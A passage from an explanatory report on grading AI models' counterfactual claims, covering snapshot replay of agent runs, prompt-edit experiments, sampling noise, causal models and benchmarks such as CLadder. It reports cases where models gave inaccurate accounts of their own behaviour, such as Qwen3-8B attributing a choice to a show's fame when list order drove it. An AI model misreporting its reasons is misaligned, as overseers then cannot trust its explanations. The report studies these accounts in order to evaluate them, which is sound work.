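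Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, address groups too small to have usable data. They simulated a population with 32,768 subgroups and trained a small neural network on the roughly 2,000 that each had at least 1,300 trial participants and 1,300 records. Its predictions of the lower and upper bounds on the PNS were off by an average of 0.022 and 0.025, respectively. However, one set of equations generated all the subgroups, which probably made the pattern easier to learn than it would be in hospital data. The method could let evaluators test an AI's answers about much more specific kinds of patient, but like the calculations by Cheng and colleagues, it doesn't narrow any interval.

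None of these papers uses the bounds to grade or train a language model, though others may have. Wang and Li's experiment comes closest, training neural networks to predict the bounds from 15 yes-or-no characteristics of a subgroup. One was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its predicted upper bounds were off by 0.106 on average, about four times the error of the simpler network.

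## Replaying the other action in systems that can be reset

We could not tell populations A and D apart because nobody could observe the same person both with and without the action. Some systems, such as computer programs, can be observed both ways. An evaluator can save a program's complete state, let the program act, then restore that state, make the program take the other action and observe what happens. This is a nearly ideal form of Holland's scientific solution, because the restored copy is in the same condition as the original and the first run has not affected it.

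To replay the other action, the evaluator needs a saved state that contains everything that affects the outcome, and a way to change the action without changing anything else. Everything the program depends on externally must also be unchanged since the state was saved. When these conditions hold, she gets a reference answer for a single case without comparing it with other cases.

### From a snapshot to a success rate

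Suppose an AI agent has to fix a bug in how a program handles dates. It edits the file that reads dates, and the program's tests fail. When asked afterwards, the agent says the tests would have passed if it had edited the file that stores dates instead.

To check the answer, the evaluator restores a snapshot taken just before the edit. It contains the files, the running processes, any database, the clock and the agent's conversation so far. The other file could be edited in many ways, so she has to choose a specific edit. She can write it herself, or instruct the agent to edit that file and then delete the instruction from the conversation so that it doesn't give the agent a hint later. The second method tests what this agent would have written, which may be worse than the best possible edit.

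The agent's later steps vary from run to run, so she continues from the new edit 40 times. Say the tests pass in 28 of the continuations, or 70%. She also continues 40 times from the edit the agent actually made, and 12 of those pass, or 30%. She needs this second batch even though the original run failed, because that run was only one sample from a process that succeeds about 30% of the time. Comparing 70% with a single failure would exaggerate the benefit of editing the other file. The estimated difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10.

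The agent's claim that the other edit "would have passed" is therefore too strong, though "would probably have passed" is right. If the agent had put the chance at 90%, its squared error would be (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. About 0.005 of that is noise from using only 40 continuations, which the evaluator can subtract as she would for a trial. Running more continuations would reduce the noise; this would take more computing time but put no patient at risk.

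### Finding the step that went wrong

An evaluator can also restore a failed run at several points and see where its prospects collapsed. Suppose she takes a snapshot at the start and after each of the agent's five steps, and continues 50 times from each:

| Point in the run | Continuations that pass | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 62% | |
| Reads the bug report | 60% | −2 |
| Finds the faulty function | 66% | +6 |
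| Edits the wrong file | 24% | −42 |
| Runs only some of the tests | 20% | −4 |
| Submits the work | 0% | −20 |

The credit for step k is V(k) − V(k−1), where V(k) is the success rate after step k. When the credits are added up, the intermediate rates cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the starting rate, here −62 points. The wrong edit caused most of this drop, and submitting the work removed the remaining chance of noticing the mistake.

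Developers can train an agent on such credits. A simpler training method gives every step the score of the whole run, so a failed run discourages the agent from finding the faulty function as much as from editing the wrong file. Step credits distinguish these two actions, but they are noisy. With 50 continuations at each point, the standard error of a change can reach 10 points, so only the 42-point drop in the table is clearly larger than the noise. The submission is an exception, since nothing random happens after it. Checking every step of a 200-step run this way would take about 10,000 continuations. If the success rate never rises, the evaluator can find a single large drop with about eight snapshots by testing the midpoint, then repeatedly testing the midpoint of the half that contains the drop. This search can go wrong if the run recovers and fails again.

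Blaming the earliest step at which some replacement led to success becomes unreliable with many attempts. From a position with a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts will produce at least one success 64% of the time, so this method can blame a step that made hardly any difference. The credits also depend on which agent continues after the replacement. A more capable agent might notice the wrong edit and undo it, in which case the same step would lower its chance of success by only a few percentage points.

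### Editing a prompt and asking the model again

A language model is convenient for replay because a fresh copy has no memory of having answered before. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test claims about why a model behaved as it did. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed a and b, with the code otherwise unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. With a comment explaining what the two parameters really do, the error rate was still about 73%, so a claim that a clearer comment would have prevented the mistake would have been wrong.

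Rerunning a model with a changed prompt can contradict the reasons it gives. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the show was last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although it was just as famous.

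Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole procedure. One AI model reads thousands of responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and picks out surprising behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question to decide whether a response shows the behaviour, and this question stays fixed. An agent then tries different edits to the prompt, and another model applies the question to 30 new responses for each edit. The results become claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Claims in between are left out.

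The gap protects the labels from noise. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, the chance that two batches of 30 responses will differ by at least 50 points is less than one in a thousand. To save money, the team used batches of 10 for training data, which raises the chance to about 4%. The gap also makes the test easier than real use, where many edits have middling effects. The test was made easier still by a filter that removed between a third and two thirds of the claims because their causes were too vague.

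Even so, the claims are not trivial to judge, because the false ones are about edits that the agent had thought worth trying. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript for each of 1,294 claims about Gemma and estimated the chance that the claim was true. It gave a true claim a higher estimate than a false one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Karvonen and colleagues then gave it three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved this result. They did not let it run the edit, because that would have been the experiment itself.

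### Training a model to predict its own answers

The same claims can serve as training targets. The model sees its own response and a proposed edit, answers yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour, and learns from the measured result. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 claims each. They then tested them on a task absent from the training data, in which the prompt contained a cue such as the user's own opinion or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The models had to say whether they would have answered differently without the cue. The accuracies below follow from the published error rates, on sets where half the answers were yes:

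| Model | Cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, shown the same transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam hint | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam hint | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model answered that the cue had mattered in nearly every case, while the large model nearly always answered that it had not. Training improved both, but the large model still missed most of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer.

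Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the trained models had learned to introspect. They trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then repeated the comparison with data about Llama. The model trained on claims about itself did no better than the other one. It seems to have learned what sort of edits tend to matter, which an outsider can learn too. They note that another team found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models, in the narrower setting of planted hints, so the question is still open. Until it is settled, a model's account of what would have changed its answer deserves no more trust than a well-trained observer's prediction.

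Longer explanations fared worse. When the models learned to write out the causes of their behaviour, their explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific, confident counterfactual claims that were often wrong. Training on replays also changes the model, and the labels, which describe the original model, become less accurate as its behaviour drifts. Karvonen and colleagues nearly eliminated the drift in Qwen3-8B by penalizing changes in its ordinary responses, but this did not make its predictions more accurate.

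### Fresh draws and reused noise

All these replays draw new random numbers, so they show what would tend to happen under the edited prompt. To find out what would have happened in one particular run, the evaluator has to reuse that run's random numbers, and the answer then depends on how the program turns random numbers into choices.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 60% of the time when the prompt contains a hint and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Two different samplers can produce these percentages. Both draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and with the hint, both answer "yes" if u is below 0.6. Without the hint, the first answers "yes" if u is below 0.4, and the second answers "yes" if u is at least 0.6. In a run with the hint where u was 0.3, both samplers answered "yes". Without the hint, the same u would have led the first to answer "yes" and the second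 to answer "no".

| | Fresh draws | First sampler, noise reused | Second sampler, noise reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with the hint | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Yes" without the hint | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that a "yes" would have been "no" without the hint | 60% | 33% | 100% |
| Pairs of runs needed for a 5-point standard error | 192 | 64 | 384 |

The third row repeats the probabilities of necessity in populations B, A and C of the 60/40 trial because, in both cases, frequencies alone do not identify the joint probabilities. Here, though, the evaluator can read the program's code to find out which sampler it uses.

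The last row shows how shared noise affects the number of paired runs needed to estimate the hint's average effect. Each pair runs the model with and without the hint, and the estimate is the average difference. The number of pairs needed falls to a third with the first sampler, which makes the two runs agree as often as possible, and doubles with the second, which makes them disagree as often as possible.

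In a long agent run, reused random numbers soon stop corresponding to the same choices in both branches. Once the branches have produced different text, the random number used to sample a file name in one may be used to sample a comma in the other.

### The dispute over counterfactual stability

Real language models choose among many thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments they write with. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a sampling method called Gumbel-max that two earlier teams, led by Chatzi and by Ravfogel, used to generate counterfactual text. The model gives every token v a score λ(v), the method adds an independent random number U(v) drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the highest total wins:

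chosen token = the v with the largest λ(v) + U(v)

Drawing the numbers U(v) from a Gumbel distribution means that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. To ask what the model would have written after a different prompt, the evaluator keeps these numbers and replaces the scores. If nobody recorded the numbers, she repeats the abduction step by working out which ones could have produced the observed token, then averages over those. With only two options, Gumbel-max gives the same answers as the first sampler above.

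Chatzi and Ravfogel's teams chose this method because it guarantees counterfactual stability. Let P be a token's probability under the original prompt and P′ its probability under the new one. Another token y′ may replace the observed token y only if its probability rose by a larger factor:

P′(y′)/P(y′) > P′(y)/P(y)

This is appealing because a run that already ended in "no" should not switch to "yes" if the edited prompt makes "no" relatively more likely. With two options, this requirement amounts to the monotonicity assumption and fixes the probability in the table at one third.

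*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that stability is an added bias and that fresh draws give the proper meaning of the counterfactual. Beckers considers 1,000 outcomes that are equally likely both before and after a change. Stability then implies that the outcome would certainly have been the same, although nothing in the observation seems to support this. He adds that some programs start their random numbers from the clock. If we took the noise in such a program literally, its counterfactual answer to another prompt could depend on whether we imagine asking on Tuesday or Wednesday. Stability can also be unhelpful in practice, for example when a researcher is looking for small edits that produce very different answers.

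Several samplers satisfy stability but disagree with one another. Beckers cites a case with three options that had probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, in which the second was observed. The change raises the first to 40% and the third to 60%, and lowers the second to zero. Fresh draws would pick the first and third options 40% and 60% of the time, but Gumbel-max picks them 35% and 65% of the time. This is because the second option's win rules out very high random numbers for the other two, and without those the option with the bigger increase wins more often. Beckers sees no justification for the third option's extra five points. A defender could reply that they follow from the noise if the program really samples this way, but they are uninformative about a program that samples differently.

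Beckers gets stability without Gumbel-max by taking fresh draws and excluding the replacements that stability forbids. In the hint example, runs that ended in "yes" would then have ended in "no" 60% of the time without the hint, and runs that ended in "no" would always have stayed there. The overall rate of "no" would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1, or 76%, yet the model answers "no" only 60% of the time without the hint. Pona and colleagues require counterfactual answers to average out to the ordinary frequencies, which seems reasonable. Plain fresh draws and Gumbel-max both meet this requirement.

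Pona and colleagues criticise Gumbel-max for a different reason. It favours the observed token even if the token's meaning has changed. In their example, an agent in a text game picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear. Their alternative first classifies each action by its meaning, for instance as cautious or bold, and carries over the caution instead of the option number. In their tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the counterfactual actions closer in meaning to the original ones. The method was built to do this, so the tests don't show that its answers are truer. The result also depends on which features the evaluator carries over.

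For grading, it makes sense to state in the question which of the two is meant. Fresh draws are the better default because anyone who can use the model can produce them, while few companies reveal their models' random numbers.

### Forecasting worlds that can be rerun

Historians and intelligence analysts also make claims about what would have happened, and nobody can rerun their cases. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the FOCUS program to find out which methods make such claims more accurate. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* argued that little evidence showed organizations usually draw the right lessons from past failures. The psychologist Barbara Mellers took part with Philip Tetlock and some of their "superforecasters". She told Luckbox magazine that they checked counterfactual forecasts against simulated games (*The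 Superforecasters*). According to one participant, these included the strategy game *Civilization V*.

According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, hundreds of people made predictions in complex simulations, and the program helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly. The summary gives no accuracy figures and does not compare methods, so it shows that the test can be run on a large scale, but not how good people are at counterfactual forecasting or which techniques improve it.

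*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to language models, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A forecaster reads a report on the state of the game at turn 60 and predicts, for example, whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For counterfactual questions, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change and let the copy play on. The change was either turning a civilization's government into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models compared, forecasts that took the change into account were on average closer to the outcome in the altered game than the models' original forecasts.

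The improvement was small, and the forecasts were still poor. Lee and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. The model scored 0.169 with no change and 0.165 with a meaningless "if" clause, but 0.360 when the question was about the switch to a republic. They conclude that the model responded to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". Answering 50% every time would score 0.25 on the usual version of the Brier score, which is better than the model did on the republic questions.

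Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations. So far they have scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so the score reflects both the model's mistakes and chance. They propose continuing each game many times with different random numbers. The tests also don't yet have a useful human comparison. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 ordinary forecasting questions, and their pooled answers did about as well as giving every option equal probability.

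### Where replay breaks down

Replay works best for programs that run in isolation, which is also why generated programs make good training material. Many agents work on live websites, which an evaluator can't reset. If an agent buys the last seat on a flight, the flight will be full in any later replay, whichever action the agent takes. An evaluator can record every page the agent received and serve the recordings during the replay, but the other action usually leads to pages that the original run never requested. A private copy of the website solves this for shopping baskets and search results, though its stock and prices won't react to other customers as the real ones would.

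People can't be reset, so a customer who has read one version of an email can't read a second version as if she had never seen the first. The evaluator can have a language model play the customer and reset it as often as she likes, but then she learns only what would have happened with the simulated customer, not the real one. Li and Ji found that simulated people can give realistic answers and still respond to a treatment differently than real people would.

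Hidden state is harder to notice. A company may update the model behind an agent without announcing it, a service may limit how many requests it accepts per hour, or an earlier run may have left a file in a folder outside the snapshot. Replaying the original action first is a good precaution. If the program is deterministic, the new record should be identical to the original. Otherwise, the success rate should match that of earlier runs from the same state. A mismatch shows that something is missing from the snapshot, but a match doesn't prove that the snapshot is complete, because the missing piece may affect only the other action. For example, if the agent never opened the second file in the original run, replaying that run will not reveal that someone has since changed it.

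Simulators raise the most serious problem, because a replay shows what would happen in the simulator, which may differ from what would happen in reality. Suppose a simulated hospital gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving with steroids, but the true figure is 55%. Increasing the number of replays from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 4.6 points to under half a point, but the estimate remains about 15 points too high. An AI that correctly says 55% would lose marks, and more replays would make the evaluator more confident that the AI was wrong.

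She can compare the simulator's results with hospital records for the treatments that doctors chose, but as with populations A and D, agreement there doesn't guarantee that the simulator is right about the treatments they withheld. Another check is whether models that forecast well in the simulated world also forecast well in the real one. Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models between scores on their Freeciv questions and scores on real-world forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead and only 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead. These figures are for ordinary forecasts, whose answers eventually become known. Questions about real-world interventions have no such answers to compare with. Freeciv's computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, so a model that has learned how they react to a richer neighbour may still be wrong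 about how a government would react.

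## Grading against a causal model the evaluator assumes

An evaluator can write down equations for how a patient's illness develops and rerun them with the action that wasn't taken, even though she can't return the patient to an earlier state as she can a computer program. This gives her a reference answer for a single patient, which a trial can't. But other equations may fit all the same data and give a different answer.

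### Abduction, action and prediction

Suppose an evaluator models the number of days a patient takes to recover from an infection as

days = 10 − 3T + U

T is 1 with treatment and 0 without. U covers everything else that makes a patient faster or slower than average. Its distribution is symmetric around zero, so being 4 days slow is as likely as being 4 days fast. One untreated patient took 14 days, and an AI claims that she would have taken 11 with treatment. The evaluator can check this with Pearl's three steps:

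1. Abduction: infer U from what happened. Since 14 = 10 + U, U is 4.
2. Action: set T to 1 and leave the rest of the equation alone.
3. Prediction: keep U at 4 and calculate 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 days.

The AI gets full marks. Now suppose that a second evaluator prefers this model:

days = 10 − 3T + (1 − 2T)U

Without treatment, both models give 10 + U. With treatment, the original model gives 7 + U and the new one gives 7 − U. Because U is symmetric, these have the same distribution, so both models predict the same average, spread and share of quick recoveries in each arm of a trial. For our patient U is again 4, but the new model puts her recovery with treatment at 7 − 4 = 3 days, so the second evaluator would mark the AI's answer as off by eight days.

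We can call the original the parallel model, because treatment shortens everyone's illness by three days, and the new one the mirror model, because treatment makes slow patients fast and fast patients slow. A patient who recovered in 6 days untreated would have taken 3 days with treatment in the parallel model and 11 in the mirror model. Most doctors would find the mirror model odd because of what they know about infections, but both models fit the data from a trial of any size equally well. Less extreme models lie in between. If U follows a bell curve and a patient's U with treatment has correlation ρ with her U without it, a patient who took 14 days untreated has an expected recovery time with treatment of 7 + 4ρ days, which is 9 days at a correlation of one half and 7 days at zero.

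Often the evidence narrows U down without fixing it, and abduction then gives probabilities for its possible values. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented drug that saves every patient with a natural resistance to a disease and none of the others. Some patients of both kinds survive without it. In the model, 48.3% of the population went untreated and died, made up of 1.05% who had resistance and 47.25% who did not. The drug would have saved only those with resistance, so the chance that a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug is 1.05 out of 48.3, or about 2%.

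### The causal hierarchy theorem

The recovery models predict the same results for every trial but give different counterfactual answers about a patient. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such disagreement is normal. In their terms, the top rung of Pearl's ladder collapses to the middle one if every model that matches the true model on all questions about interventions also matches it on all counterfactual questions. Their causal hierarchy theorem implies that if we drew a structural causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that any rung would collapse to a lower one is zero. Even someone who knew the result of every possible experiment therefore couldn't answer some counterfactual questions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models that describe a system more coarsely.

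Their example is a more extreme version of populations A and C in the 60/40 trial. The survival rate is 50% with or without a treatment, either because the treatment affects nobody or because it saves half the patients and kills the other half. If a patient took the treatment and died, the probability that they would have lived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

The theorem guarantees that rival models differ on something, but the difference may be tiny, so it doesn't follow that any grade for a counterfactual answer is arbitrary. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival for their drug example by shifting a little probability around, and the counterfactual probability they examine changes by half a percentage point.

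For that example, we can also calculate an interval that holds across models, as in the section on limits. If everyone took the drug, 25% of the population would survive. Patients who actually took it and survived make up 21.5% of the population, so the other 3.5% are untreated patients who would have survived with the drug. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3%. At most 3.5 out of 48.3, or 7%, of them would have lived with the drug, whichever model is true. An evaluator could safely reject an AI's claim that half of them would have lived.

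The theorem also allows every possible model. An evaluator who can exclude some of them, perhaps because she knows the treatment hurts nobody, may be left with a single answer. Real systems are also not drawn at random. Bareinboim and colleagues note that collapse can happen when the relationships are deterministic, and an evaluator can often read the equations of a computer program directly.

### Questions that state their own model

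An evaluator can avoid the problem by stating the model in the question. If she tells the AI to assume that days = 10 − 3T + U, the answer for our patient is 11 and the mirror model is irrelevant. Grading is exact, and developers can generate as many such questions as they like for training. But a correct answer shows only that the AI can deduce a conclusion from premises, not that it would choose sensible premises for a real patient.

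CLadder is the best-known test of this kind. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), CLadder's makers built 10,000 questions from causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, and had a program calculate the answers. The questions cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reports that each variable has two values and that a template turns the graph and the question into English. The AI answers yes or no.

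The best current models answer over 90% of the questions correctly, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that this requires little causal reasoning. Many of the questions about average effects state how often the outcome occurs with and without the action, then ask whether the action would make the outcome more frequent. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the expected answer. The same comparison would give the wrong answer for the records we used to narrow the interval in the 60/40 trial, where the patients who acted succeeded less often even though the action helped.

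Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right. They also deleted information that the calculation requires. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the team removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

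Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. Correct answers without the graph are weak evidence for this, because a capable reader could guess the graph from the story, or compare the two numbers and still be right. Correct answers without the probabilities are better evidence of a shortcut, because nobody can calculate the answer without them. These results show only that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, not that the models are incapable of it.

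*CounterBench* (2025) is a similar test that contains only counterfactual questions and uses abstract names for the variables. The published scores on it conflict. Clarke and colleagues report that every frontier model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report 76.7% to 85.7% for six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two teams may have used different prompts, allowed different amounts of reasoning or extracted the answers differently. Even the higher scores prove little, because the random forest that Clarke and colleagues had trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench without further training.

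In arithmetic, an evaluator can state a model that is beyond dispute. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) used the rule that a number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. It tested language models with direct questions about the numbers from 1 to 400, and then with counterfactual ones, such as whether 10 would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3. The expected answer is yes, because 10 is even and under the rule only divisibility by 2 and 3 matters. A mathematician might object that 10 can't be divisible by 3, so even here the question makes sense only once the evaluator has specified what to hold fixed.

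They then used each model's answers to calculate two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a number divisible by both 3 and 6 would not have been divisible by 6 if it weren't divisible by 3. Its true value is 1. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a number divisible by neither would have been divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3. Its true value is about one half, since half of these numbers are even. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 for necessity and 0.505 for sufficiency. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the direct questions almost perfectly but got over a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong.

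These quantities are useful because they magnify mistakes that look minor as an error rate. González and Nori calculate the probability of necessity as

[P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

where X = 1 means divisible by 3 and Y = 1 means divisible by 6. In the range they used, 16.5% of numbers are divisible by 6 and none would be without being divisible by 3, so the formula gives 0.165/0.165 = 1. If a model wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of numbers when told to suppose they aren't divisible by 3, the result falls to 0.115/0.165, or 0.70. At 20% it is −0.21, which is impossible for a probability. González and Nori saw the same pattern when they added random errors to correct answers.

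But the formula assumes monotonicity, which fails in another of the problems. That problem asks how much the first of three whole numbers being even matters to whether their sum is even. Changing the first number from even to odd always changes whether the sum is even, so if both are even, the probability of necessity is exactly 1. But half of all the sums are even whether the first number is even or odd, so the formula gives (0.5 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0. A program that guessed at random would match this zero on average. GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, matched the reference value for necessity on this problem, though not the one for sufficiency. An evaluator who knows the true model completely can therefore still introduce an error by adding an assumption to the scoring.

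Only GPT-4 matched the reference values for both quantities, and only on divisibility by 6. All three models are far behind current ones. Clarke and colleagues mention a 2025 follow-up, co-written by González and Nori, in which OpenAI's o1 was the only model whose performance did not decline as the reasoning became more complex. That suggests quick progress on problems of this type, although o1 is now old too.

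### Real patients and uncertain equations

With a real patient, nobody can supply the true equations. If the mirror model is true and the evaluator grades with the parallel model, she rewards the AI for saying 11 days when the correct answer is 3. As with a faulty simulator, grading more cases won't expose the mistake.

Medical diagnosis shows how hard it is to validate such a model. In *Improving the Accuracy of Medical Diagnosis with Causal Machine Learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) compared two ways of ranking the diseases a patient might have. The usual method ranks diseases by how probable each is given the symptoms, while their counterfactual method ranks them by how many of the symptoms would disappear if a doctor cured the disease. They tested both methods on written case descriptions against 44 doctors. The usual method placed in the top 48% of the doctors and the counterfactual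 method in the top 25%.

This is good evidence that the counterfactual ranking helps find the right disease. It is weaker evidence that the counterfactuals are accurate, because the test checked the name of the disease and nobody cured it to see which symptoms went away. A model could rank the right disease first even if its estimate of how many symptoms a cure would remove was badly wrong.

Evaluators can sometimes test part of a model with data they already have. Suppose the trial of our infection treatment recorded age, and untreated patients over 70 took 12 days on average to recover, while younger ones took 8. In the mirror model, whatever slows recovery without treatment speeds it up with treatment, so treated patients over 70 should take 5 days on average. The parallel model predicts 9. If the trial finds 9, the mirror model as written is false.

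A weaker version of the mirror model is still possible, in which age adds the same two days in both arms and only the deviation that age doesn't explain reverses. If our patient is over 70, age explains two of her four extra days. The parallel model still gives 11 days with treatment, while the weaker mirror model gives 9 − 2 = 7. The two models now differ by four days instead of eight, and accounting for other background characteristics that predict recovery could reduce the difference further.

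### Open-ended questions and hidden models

Many counterfactual questions are too broad to model with equations. Wang and colleagues collected 220 of them from sites such as Quora and an alternate history forum. One question is what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. Because such questions have many plausible answers, Wang and colleagues score the explanation instead of comparing its conclusion with a reference answer. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into claims linked by cause and effect, and the process score is the share of these links that pass a check. GPT-5.4 also marks the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, which gives the rubric score. The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores.

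GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four models scored between 52 and 56. The most common fault among the weak answers was jumping from the premise to a distant consequence without explaining how one led to the other.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score measures whether a causal link is coherent and supported in the text, not whether it is true. The judge is instructed to accept a link if the answer states it clearly, and to ignore outside knowledge. "Women flew combat missions, and as a result Japan surrendered in 1943" would therefore pass.

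Judgments about the world therefore have to come from the rubric, which is in effect a causal model in prose. To get top marks on the wartime effects, an answer about the pilots must weigh the extra pilots and their symbolic value against training bottlenecks, aircraft supply, combat losses and prejudice among commanders. The rubric leaves the conclusion open but specifies which causes an answer has to discuss.

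Another criterion fixes the meaning of the question by requiring a credible change in earlier American history that would have made female combat pilots acceptable by the 1940s. Pearl's action step instead changes only the policy and leaves the past as it was. The sample answer that Wang and colleagues print took the second approach, beginning "If the United States had allowed women to serve as combat pilots". It got 3 out of 10 on this criterion, although the prompt had only told the model to answer carefully and directly. The two readings lead to different histories, because if attitudes to women had changed by 1910, much besides the air force would have been different by 1942. The answer's rubric score was 50%, and would have been 55% without this criterion.

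Wang and colleagues found that their rubric scores had a correlation of 0.875 with human scores, not far below the 0.921 between human raters. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge left the ranking of the six models unchanged. So different judges apply the rubrics in much the same way, but their agreement doesn't show whether the causal assumptions in the rubrics are right. A better test would be to have historians who disagree about the war each write a rubric, and see whether the same answers still score highest.

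Rubrics are more reliable for judging mistakes that would be mistakes under any causal model, such as dropping the premise halfway through or contradicting an earlier claim.

### Publishing the model, using several, or withholding the grade

The simplest response to model dependence is to publish the causal model. Readers can then see that "11 days" is correct only if slow patients stay slow under treatment, and anyone who doubts this can regrade the answers. For a rubric, the author would state how she reads the question and which causes she considers important. However, AI models can learn to reproduce published assumptions. Clarke and colleagues suggest that makers of tests like CLadder keep both the generator and its questions private. An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by depositing her causal model with a third party before she collects the answers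 and publishing it afterwards. This also prevents her from adjusting it to favour a particular AI.

Another reply is to grade under several models. The table gives squared errors for four possible answers about our patient, leaving her age aside.

| AI's answer | Parallel model | Mirror model | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 64 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 7 days | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
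| 11 days | 0 | 64 | 32 | 0 |
| 15 days | 16 | 144 | 80 | 16 |

Averaging the errors rewards the answer of 7 days, which is wrong by four days in both models. An AI trained on the average would learn to present 7 days as what would have happened, though someone who gives the two models equal weight might reasonably choose it as a compromise. Taking the lower error avoids this problem because it penalizes an answer only to the extent that it is wrong under every model on the list, so 3 and 11 both pass and 15 fails.

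But an answer of 7 days also fails, even though it is the expected answer if a patient's recovery time with treatment is unrelated to her recovery time without it. The evaluator left that model off her list. Agreement among many models can mislead in the same way. Ten models that assume treatment shortens everyone's illness by a similar amount will all give about 11 days, but their agreement doesn't support that assumption. The intervals in the section on limits avoid this problem by covering every model that fits the data, but they are often too wide to reject many answers.

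The most cautious option is to withhold the grade where the models disagree. The recovery models differ by twice the size of U, so an evaluator who tolerates a difference of two days can grade only patients whose U is between −1 and 1, meaning those who recovered in 9 to 11 days without treatment. If U follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 days, these are the 38% of patients closest to the average. An AI that always answered 7 days, the average in the treated arm, would be within a day of both models on every graded case, so high marks would show only that the AI can give the trial's average. The evaluator should therefore report how many cases she graded and how well this constant answer would have done on them.

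Withholding grades also leaves answers about unusual patients ungraded, and a family is more likely to ask what would have happened when a recovery was unusually slow. For these patients, the evaluator can ask the AI for its assumption as well as its answer. The AI might answer, "She would have taken 11 days if whatever slowed her recovery would have slowed it equally under treatment, and 3 days if it would have had the opposite effect." The evaluator can check this claim exactly with the three steps, but choosing between the two assumptions still takes evidence from outside the calculation, such as the trial's results by age.

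## Training and testing in artificial worlds with known answers

A causal model of an invented world is correct by definition, unlike a model of a real illness, which may be wrong. An evaluator can write the equations herself, draw the hidden background factors at random, and run the model with one action. She shows the AI the action and the result but not the hidden factors. Then she runs the model again with the other action and the same hidden factors, and this second result is the reference answer for that unit. A computer can generate millions of such cases, enough to train an AI as well as test it. But it is hard to know whether an AI that does well in invented worlds will do well with real programs, patients and policies.

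### A program with a hidden number

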